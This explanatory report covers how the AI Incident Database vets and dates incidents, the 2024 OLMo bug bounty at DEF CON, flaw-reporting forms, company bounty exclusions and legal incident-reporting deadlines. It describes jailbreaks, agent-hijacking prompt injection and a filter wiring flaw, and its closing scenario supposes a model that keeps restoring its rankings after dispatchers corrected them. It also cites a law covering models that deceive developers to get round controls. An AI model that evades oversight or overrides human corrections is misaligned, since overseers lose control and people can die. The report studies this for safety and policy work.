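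A new incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. A submission fails the causal test if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, the leak fails because the AI didn't cause it. The harm test is fairly easy to pass. An unjustified account suspension can count, and so can a court filing that someone later corrects. A chatbot outage that thousands of people complain about doesn't count unless it caused more than inconvenience.

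Before creating an incident record, the editor searches for duplicates by company, system, place, court case, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. The editor then does a "60-second check" to confirm that the details match the source, that the event passes the causal and harm tests, that the title is cautious, and that a later article about an old event hasn't been mistaken for a report of a new one.

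Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop the quick check and turn to the detailed rules if the source is incomplete or may describe only a risk, the event may already be in the database, the date or attribution is in dispute, or the record might name a child or another vulnerable person. An editor who can't tell whether an event is new should keep the report and ask for editorial review.

None of these tests ranks submissions by severity. According to a notice on a test copy of the AI Incident Database website, editors process submissions with full details before bare links. This is efficient because a complete form saves the editor research, but it means that a death reported with only a link can wait behind a well-documented trivial error.

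### A law firm's invented citations

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated citations and other errors. After opposing lawyers noticed, the firm apologised to the judge and acknowledged that some of the errors were AI hallucinations. The AI Incident Database now records the incident as *Incident 1558*, with Atherton as the only listed editor.

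It passes the tests easily. The event is one motion, filed on a known day. Lawyers make citation mistakes without AI, but they rarely invent cases, so the harm probably depended on the AI. The harm was the extra work and confusion for the court and the other parties. If someone at the firm had caught the errors in a private draft, the editors would normally have treated it as a product error and created no incident.

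Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian all covered the story, so there are three reports of one incident. Searching for duplicates takes some judgment. The record lists another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, among the harmed parties, and a search for that name also returns Incident 1555, which concerns citation errors in one of the firm's own briefs. An editor has to read both records to see that they describe different events.

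Nobody had disclosed which AI tool the lawyers used, so the record lists the developer only as "generative AI developers". The editor used the filing date as the incident date. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), an entry in its automated news monitor, gives the date as 21 April, twelve days later, when Reuters ran the story. The difference hardly matters here, but reporters sometimes uncover an AI failure years after it happens, and a database that relied on press dates would then put it in the wrong year.

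### One or two editors

According to McGregor's slides for a NIST workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the database held 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, and people had reviewed all of them. The slides list Daniel Atherton as the only member of the editing team. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists Atherton and McGregor as incident editors and two other people as former editors. That page is partly out of date, since it still has Helen Toner on OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023. McGregor is also the executive director and holds several other positions. Most likely Atherton does nearly all the routine editing, with some help from McGregor.

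The team used to be bigger. Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Editor's Story*, profiled four editors, two of them staff and two volunteers.

Atherton is also the largest contributor, with 3,336 reports, roughly half of all reports, and 902 new incidents. The next named person on the leaderboard has 93 new incidents. Anyone can submit, but the lead editor finds much of the material, which leaves less time for reviewing other people's submissions. When the same person finds, submits and edits an incident, there may also be nobody else to catch a mistake before it goes online.

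Even so, output has risen. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025, the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and the two later roundups each give the range of incident numbers for their quarter. For the latest period, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828.

| Period | New incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
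| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 |

The monthly rate rose by about three-quarters in a year, with no sign of a larger team. Some of the increase came from working through older stories. Software may also have helped, since the October guide has rules for AI-assisted editing. These figures count only what the editors finished, so without the number of submissions received, it is unclear whether the queue grew or shrank.

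The work requires care more than rare technical knowledge. Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University, and one of the 2023 editors said they had only a layman's understanding of machine learning when they joined. Half of those active that year became editors by submitting many good incidents. Atherton and colleagues said the hardest parts of the job include working out when a harm began, who had deployed the system, who was hurt, and whether the event was an incident at all. A patient researcher could learn to do this on the job, which isn't true of virology, so the database is probably short of paid hours rather than capable people.

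### What the database costs

In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote that the project had always run on a tight budget and that its costs had begun to rise, but gave no dollar amounts. In November 2025, the site sent out enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. The following month, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free, and McGregor wondered whether some of the visitors were AI agents.

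Having more readers doesn't pay for editing, because hosting bills rise with readership and the same donations have to cover hosting, software and the work of adding incidents. Another non-profit, the Digital Safety Research Institute, provides substantial support. The *About* page lists four engineers at the institute, twice the number of incident editors.

McGregor doubts that philanthropic money is well suited to maintaining an existing project and wants long-term sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. A one-year trial led by Trustible offers sponsors early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Sponsorship could pay for more editing, but compliance firms sell more when AI looks dangerous, so sponsors should have no say in which submissions become incidents. Nothing suggests that they have influenced those decisions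 so far.

### Issues, variants and the 2022 backlog

By 2022, a backlog of warnings had built up because the database had no category for them, so more editors would not have cleared it. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another story reported that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software.

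The editors created a category called an "issue" for an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. An issue takes less work because it consists only of the report. The editor files the source without having to establish a date of harm, a victim or a deployer. But the database then has no record of an event, and if the harm happens later, someone has to remember the warning and connect it to the harm.

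This matters little for the street signs, but it matters more when people may already have been harmed. Under the current guide, a study that finds a statistical disparity in, say, an algorithm's decisions about job applicants counts as an issue until someone can identify particular cases. That puts it in the same category as purely theoretical attacks, even though applicants may have missed out on jobs.

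The second new category, the "variant", is a separate event that involves the same AI system as an incident already in the database and has similar causes and harms. Editors can group it under the first incident instead of writing a full new record, even if nobody outside the database has reported it. McGregor and colleagues hoped to collect many examples of the same failure this way and use them to test new systems.

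Grouping saves effort but can hide who was hurt, where, and how the authorities responded, so the current guide lets editors create a separate incident when those details matter. Editors also can't use the category for some of the most repetitive material, because they don't know whether the same system was involved. For example, lawyers often don't reveal which tool produced their fake citations. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

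In 2022, when the database had just over 400 incidents, McGregor and colleagues expected the number to rise almost vertically as companies released generative AI. Four years later the numbering had passed 1,800, which is fast growth but far from vertical. The harms themselves may have followed the forecast more closely. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. Nobody could have recorded these one by one, since a single hour's images outnumbered all the reports the database had taken in over eight years.

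### Questions that more review time would not settle

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) examines which incidents gave editors the most trouble, at a time when the database had more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. The researchers, who included editors of the database, picked out cases that strained their own rules and grouped the difficulties into four themes. They also examined two classification schemes that outside specialists had applied to some of the incidents. The paper was published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

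One difficulty was dating incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since some children went into foster care. An editor has to choose a date and decide whether this was one incident or thousands. The right date is also debatable for Tumbler Ridge, where the record uses the date of the shooting, February 2026, although OpenAI had decided in June 2025 not to call the police.

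Repetition was another difficulty. Reports of crashes involving the same car model often lack the technical detail needed to tell the failures apart, and investigators sometimes group them together. A language model with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times.

The third theme was harm to society as a whole. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. It is hard to identify a particular viewer who was harmed, even if the effect on the country was serious. The database accepts such cases, but Paeth and colleagues call them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

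The last was missing knowledge. Editors rarely know how a system was configured or how many people it affected, and sometimes nobody does, because the logs are gone or never existed. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a law requiring companies to report would leave gaps. A better-qualified reviewer with more time would face most of the same gaps.

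They recommend methods that work despite uncertainty. Databases need a quick way to cluster similar incidents, and specialised databases can handle narrow fields such as political deepfakes. People who classify incidents should mark each fact as known or possible, keep the passage they relied on and write down their reasoning, so others can revise the judgment later. Clear definitions and worked examples reduce disagreement between classifiers but don't remove it.

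This is sensible advice from people who have done the job, but it is supported only by selected examples. Paeth and colleagues did not count how often each difficulty arose or measure how often two editors would decide differently on the same submission. The rate of disagreement would be especially useful for a database in which one person makes most of the decisions.

### How long an incident takes to enter

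An incident can appear in the AI Incident Database late because journalists were slow to report it or because editors were slow to add it. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of the time between an event and its first published report, but it lists no chart of how long editors take to add incidents.

The total delay is easier to estimate. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026) lists all 148 incidents added to the database in those three months, and 144 of them have a date.

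| When the incident happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 | 39% |
| May 2025–April 2026 | 69 | 48% |
| Before May 2025 | 19 | 13% |

Half of the 144 incidents happened on or before 23 March, so at least half entered the database more than five weeks after they happened. A few dates are rough. Two incidents are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown date. The sample covers only incidents that were added to the database, so it doesn't measure how long rejected or forgotten submissions waited.

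For a few incidents, the two delays can be measured separately. The Sullivan & Cromwell errors took 12 days to reach the press. The AI Incident Database must have created its record on or after 17 June, because two incidents with lower numbers happened that day. It had a page for the incident by 28 June. The record therefore appeared between 57 and 68 days after the press coverage, a delay several times as long as the first.

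Two entries from November point to a wide range of delays. The front page listed both under 14 November. One was a story about a Taiwanese romance scam that a news agency had published on 2 September, and the other was about an autonomous bus that had hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November. If the editors added them on 14 November, the first took 73 days from publication and the second about five. Three cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that the editors don't simply start with the oldest story.

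The two-month delay makes little difference to an engineer who wants to learn from past failures, but someone trying to warn the public about a new kind of scam needs the information while people are still falling for it.

### What never reaches an editor

The largest gap arises before submission. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. A harm inside a private company or an ordinary government office may never become news. Companies disclose far fewer incidents than they know about, partly because a written record could be used against them in court.

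The database has also tried to record what companies and regulators did after each incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports then in the database. It found very few official responses, so readers can often learn what went wrong but not whether anyone fixed it.

Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded because they rarely make the news. One exception is Incident 1374, in which a reportedly AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. The database's rules also exclude most cases in which a system's own safeguard worked, although other developers could learn from these cases which safeguards are worth having.

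Editors miss diffuse harms for a different reason. An editor who needs a specific event and an identifiable victim will tend to notice individual cases but overlook their combined harm. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, gave Booth privacy problems, misinformation and the erosion of rights as examples of diffuse harms.

Language also affects which incidents the database records. Early in 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Several of the resulting records concern fake medical advertisements from 2024, and one Croatian case dates from 2023. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election then prompted a search through older local coverage. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet it accounts for 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July.

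This is the best evidence that editors' time limits what the database contains. The stories were already public, and they were added to the database when someone had time to look. A similar search in Indonesian or Swahili would probably find many more. But extra editors could only find published incidents, so they would improve coverage of foreign-language news much more than coverage of near misses or harms inside companies.

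### Counting trends

The same searches make trends hard to read. Atherton's roundups sort new incidents by theme. The category for robots, vehicles and other physical systems has 7 incidents for February to April 2026, and a similar category has 18 for May to July, but only 4 of those 18 are dated between May and July. Most of the others were older cases that the editors had just added. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

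Incidents also differ widely in how many people they affect. In the May to July batch, one incident covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated system reportedly banned by mistake, while two families targeted by similar scams involving a missing dog each have a separate incident. Both choices are reasonable for someone looking up a case, but the resulting count of three incidents is a poor measure of how many people AI harmed.

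A consistent classification would help, but nobody has classified the whole database by hand. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, specialists had classified 214 incidents by type of harm and 188 by technical cause, each less than a third of the database. Unless the classified incidents are a random sample, researchers can't use them to estimate, for example, what share of all incidents involved physical injury. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the reports instead. Even a perfect classifier would miss incidents that journalists didn't cover or editors didn't add.

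Some trends may still be real. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI, mostly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, and a rise that large is hard to explain by editing alone. Atherton acknowledges that growing media interest explains part of the overall increase. A researcher would also need to know how much people use a technology to say whether it is becoming more dangerous. McGregor's slides give the example of self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while total harm rises because more of them are on the road.

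Anyone counting incidents should at least sort them by when they happened instead of when they entered the database, and should expect recent totals to grow. McGregor and others are working on "nowcasting", a technique from disease surveillance that estimates how many recent cases have yet to be reported. McGregor calls it possible but "super hard". By the end of July 2026, the editors had added 56 incidents dated between May and July. If they keep working as they have, they will still be adding incidents from those months well into 2027. The 56 therefore can't be fairly compared with the count for the same months of 2025, which has had an extra year to grow.

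## Judging reports of AI model flaws: the 2024 OLMo bug bounty and FLARE-AI

Editors at the AI Incident Database judge events that have already happened. AI developers also receive reports, many from outside researchers, of flaws that have not yet harmed anyone. Some developers pay for these reports through bug bounties, which software companies have long offered to people who find security holes. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, invited hackers to find flaws in its open language model, OLMo. Its staff then spent two days judging the reports and found it difficult.

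### Why one bad answer proves little

An engineer can usually check a reported software bug, such as a password leak, by following the reporter's steps. Flaws in a language model are harder to check because the model may give a dangerous answer once and then harmless answers to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt produces a bad answer one time in 50. A reviewer who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 150 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A reporter who tries the prompt 150 times will very probably have a bad answer to show, and may not mention the harmless ones.

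Developers also change their models, which may make a flaw impossible to reproduce, and users of online services often can't tell which version they are using (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). If a reviewer can't reproduce a reported flaw, the report may be false, the failure may be rare, or the flaw may already have been fixed.

Even a bad answer that appears every time may not count as a flaw, because all language models sometimes invent facts. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two incidents in which lawyers filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. To tell whether this was the model's ordinary error rate or a deeper problem, a reviewer has to know what the developers meant the model to do and how often they expected it to fail. Developers seldom write this down. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they don't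 show which uses the developers consider the model good enough for.

### Two days at DEF CON

The OLMo exercise was held at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. To give participants something to test, the organisers wrote a new model card, a public description of what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made its claims unachievable. OLMo was supposed to handle all common uses of a language model, while a second model, WildGuard, filtered out harmful requests and answers.

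A valid report had to show that the problem was important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the model card. The judges came from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme. Their combined expertise covered language models, AI safety, computer security and law. Because they were judging their own product, volunteers took the participants' perspective and helped them improve weak reports.

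McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. If the panel worked eight hours a day, it had under five minutes per report, or about 14 minutes if three people judged separately. It coped by reviewing in layers, giving a full review only to reports that passed quicker checks. Most reports were returned to their writers at the first layer. The most common reason was that the writer gave one example of a known weakness without evidence of a wider pattern.

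The paper does not report how many submissions the panel accepted, but the prize money gives a rough range. The panel paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. One participant earned $2,350, which fits a $1,000 bonus, two payments of $500 and seven of $50. The remaining $5,050 could have been as few as 11 payments or as many as 101. If there were no other bonuses and every accepted report earned money, the panel accepted between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports. Since $2,600 was left over, the panel's standards probably limited the awards more than its budget did.

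### Rules that changed during the first day

The participant who earned $2,350, a security engineer, began by submitting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The panel turned them down because each showed only that one prompt had worked once. Later on the first day, the panel introduced the $50 payments to keep people interested, and participants realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

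Both refusals frustrated the engineer. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures, and he won the bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend limited payments for single examples, with the main rewards reserved for systematic failures. They also say the event would have failed if staff couldn't have talked to participants in person, which is discouraging for a company that receives its reports through a website.

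Reading the jailbreaks was useful even though most proved little individually. While processing them, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more loosely than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many seemingly separate reports resulted partly from this one decision. Participants could not see how the two models were connected, so only the developer's side could have traced the reports to a common cause.

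Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card seemed to allow this use, but another document, which participants had not seen, ruled it out. The panel accepted the point and changed the card. McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes a repeat of the lawyers' fake citations much less likely among responsible users. This is probably optimistic, because lawyers who don't check a chatbot's citations are unlikely to have read its model card, and changing the card did not stop OLMo from answering legal questions.

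The panel needed specialist knowledge to judge some reports, such as those that depended on whether a chemical formula was dangerous or illegal. It had access to legal experts and was able to judge every report, partly because hackers tend to look for similar things. A model with millions of ordinary users would attract more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues advise a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use to prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. This would shorten the queue, but a shortage of reviewers could then limit what the public may use a model for.

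The panel's main difficulty was that it was still working out what deserved a reward while participants were already submitting reports. More judges would have given each report more time but would not have solved this problem.

### What reporting forms leave out

A company that can't talk to each reporter has to rely on its form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms and proposed reporting schemes, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. These are some of the forms, with FLARE-AI, the one they built themselves:

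| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a register of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

MITRE ATLAS's reporting form has 53 fields but covers fewer kinds of information than FLARE-AI's, which has at most 30.

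Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. The same Claude model can run on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product, and a fault may lie in any of these. Location matters because laws differ. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because publication makes the flaw more urgent. Of the 12 forms, only those of Google and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center collect this.

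### How FLARE-AI sorts a report

FLARE-AI users start by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops and the user sees directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers place the report in one of four types (incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions follow. Someone reporting a billing bot's mistakes, for example, doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

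The six required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. For a flaw that appears one time in 50, the session identifier may be the most useful, since the developer can look up what happened without reproducing it.

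At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. The reporter can send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it and send it privately. Sending it to many recipients helps when one jailbreak works on models from several companies, but it also moves work from reporters to reviewers. A reporter can send a report to five organisations in a few clicks, and each of them then has to triage it.

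Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found before. The researchers found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option for details they didn't have, and the designers made changes in response. The sessions showed that experts could use the form and help improve it, but they provided little evidence about ordinary users and none about whether developers triage the resulting reports faster. The paper leaves the effects on reporting rates and triage to future research.

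### The cost of another question

Reporters told the designers they wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose 100 people a week have a flaw to report, and reviewers have 40 hours a week. A report with six fields takes an hour to judge. Each extra required field shortens the review by two minutes but makes 3 per cent of the remaining reporters give up.

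| Extra required fields | Reports received | Minutes per review | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 6 | 83 | 48 | 50 |
| 12 | 69 | 36 | 67 |
| 18 | 58 | 24 | 58 |

Adding up to about a dozen fields to the report form lets reviewers get through more reports, because they had more than they could handle and the fields help them work faster. Beyond that, reviewers have time to spare, and each new field only reduces the number of reports. A developer with a long backlog should therefore ask for more fields than a developer whose reviewers keep up.

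Suppose instead that the form's 12 fields are optional, half the reporters fill them in and nobody gives up on the form. Reviewers who start with the complete reports can finish all 50 of them and 10 others. That total of 60 is slightly lower than the 67 they would finish with required fields, but the 40 unread reports are at least on file. With required fields, 31 people would never have sent a report. However, a serious flaw with a sketchy description could wait indefinitely, as with bare links at the AI Incident Database.

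The calculation's weakest assumption is that all reporters are alike. If busy experts give up first, a longer form loses the best reports. Someone using a language model can fill in 18 fields as easily as six, so extra fields may deter careful people more than those who send the AI-written reports that have flooded some software projects. A developer could test this by randomly assigning reporters to one of two versions of its form and comparing how many serious flaws each version brought in.

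### What company bounties exclude

A company can also shorten its queue by declaring some flaws out of scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent of the companies, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws specifically. Every policy that listed unauthorised access to data as an AI flaw accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

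The large developers' current rules follow the same pattern. In its public bounty rules dated May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks researchers to report these by email instead. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a different email address for users with similar concerns. Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and alignment issues from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, although it pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google directs people to the reporting buttons inside its products.

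In March, OpenAI (2026) went further than most by opening a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security holes. It covers AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. The last category would have been relevant to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested fixes.

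Companies mostly justify these exclusions by the nature of the flaw. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected and five cited poor reproducibility. OpenAI told researchers that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Since blocking one prompt may leave thousands of variations, this is a reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak, but a weaker one against reading the reports. At DEF CON, the panel found the WildGuard mistake by reading reports that a stricter programme would have excluded.

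A flaw that earns no reward may still get a review if someone reads the separate inbox. But unpaid reporters have less reason to spend time collecting evidence, so their reports are likely to be harder to judge. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, yet only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap comes from the database's reliance on news stories, which rarely cover quietly repaired data leaks.

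### Tests of reproducibility and severity

OpenAI's safety bounty deals with varying outputs by requiring that an attack that hijacks an agent work at least 50 per cent of the time. This is clearer than anything the DEF CON panel started with, but the result depends on how many times reviewers try the attack, which the announcement doesn't specify. With ten tries, an attack that really works 60 per cent of the time would fail the test about one time in six, and one that works 40 per cent of the time would pass more than a third of the time. With 100 tries, both error rates fall to 3 per cent or less.

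The cut-off is also a poor measure of danger. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page that 1,000 agents read, an attack that works one time in ten will hijack about 100 of them. OpenAI's rule keeps reviewers from chasing results they can't repeat, but it also excludes attacks like this one.

For some jailbreaks, companies have replaced open-ended judgment with a fixed task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all of the program's ten biology and chemistry safety questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered the same amount for a jailbreak that worked across many topics. A prompt that succeeds on ten questions is much better evidence of a pattern than one bad answer, so reviewers avoid the argument that took up the first day at DEF CON. They still need someone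 who can tell whether the answers are correct, and a fixed task can't reveal harms its designers didn't think of.

Published severity ratings cover security much better than content. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without the user clicking anything, and as important if the user has to click. For harmful content, it decides only whether a report is in scope and assigns no severity rating. Its list of content problems includes both help with a biological weapon and offensive language, but the published scheme doesn't rank one above the other. Its reviewers presumably rank them using their own judgment.

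Deciding whether a report is in scope can itself require an expert. Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content covers information that is "not readily available publicly". Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that people could already find online. Both limits sensibly save time on harmless material, but a generalist who searches for a laboratory method and finds something similar may not notice that the model has supplied the one step missing from the public version.

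Companies promise a quick acknowledgement more readily than a quick decision. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic then promises only its "best efforts" to finish investigating promptly. Its bounty rules set no response time for jailbreaks and other safety problems, which it asks people to report by email.

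## Reporting deadlines in AI law and the agencies that receive the reports

Companies decide for themselves how quickly to answer outside researchers, but legislators have begun to set deadlines for companies to report the most serious AI incidents to a government agency. These deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. Most of these laws include much less detail about what the agency must do after it receives a report.

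### Who must report, and since when

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and ranking emergency calls, to report every serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The supplier has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report most other serious incidents.

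Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, but the article applies to suppliers of high-risk systems, and few if any systems legally count as high-risk until the definitions apply. Systems already on sale when the rules start stay exempt until their suppliers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

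Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines. Those for incidents involving infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm match the deadlines in Article 73, and the code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model.

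California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

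The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, has four parts:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

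Only the last can apply before any harm occurs. Under the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors examine incident records, they could find incidents that a company failed to report, which an agency can't identify from the reports it receives.

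| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Supplier of the system | National authority or EU AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU, most capable models | Model developer | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days (voluntary code) |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger | Frontier developer | Suitable authority, such as police | 24 hours |
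| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

### One death on several clocks

Suppose a European ambulance service buys software that ranks emergency calls and runs on a Californian company's frontier model. The software goes on sale in January 2028. On 1 March it ranks a man's heart attack as non-urgent, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. Four days later the service listens to the recording and suspects the software. The service tells the supplier on day 7. The supplier traces the ranking to the model and tells the model's developer on day 9. On day 20 the developer finds the cause, a February update that made the model worse at understanding callers who are short of breath.

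Under Article 73, the ten days start when the supplier "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer here is the ambulance service, so the supplier's deadline is day 14 if the service's suspicion counts and day 17 if only the supplier's own knowledge does. Ten days is the maximum, and the supplier must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death, probably on day 7. Under the code, the model developer's ten days start when it learns that its model was involved, so its report is due on day 19.

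The man's death triggers no reporting deadline in California or New York, because a single death caused by a wrong answer is not a critical safety incident there, however strong the evidence. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it either, and it did not deceive anyone. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, because she had not yet hurt anyone.

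The American reporting deadlines would also start to run if, on day 20, the developer's logs showed that the model kept restoring its own rankings after dispatchers corrected them. That would arguably be a loss of control that caused a death.

| Duty | Clock starts | Last day for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, software supplier | Day 4 or 7 | Day 14 or 17 |
| EU, model developer | Day 9 | Day 19 |
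| California, danger continuing | Day 20 | Day 21 |
| New York, if counted from the same discovery | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| California, danger over | Day 20 | Day 35 |

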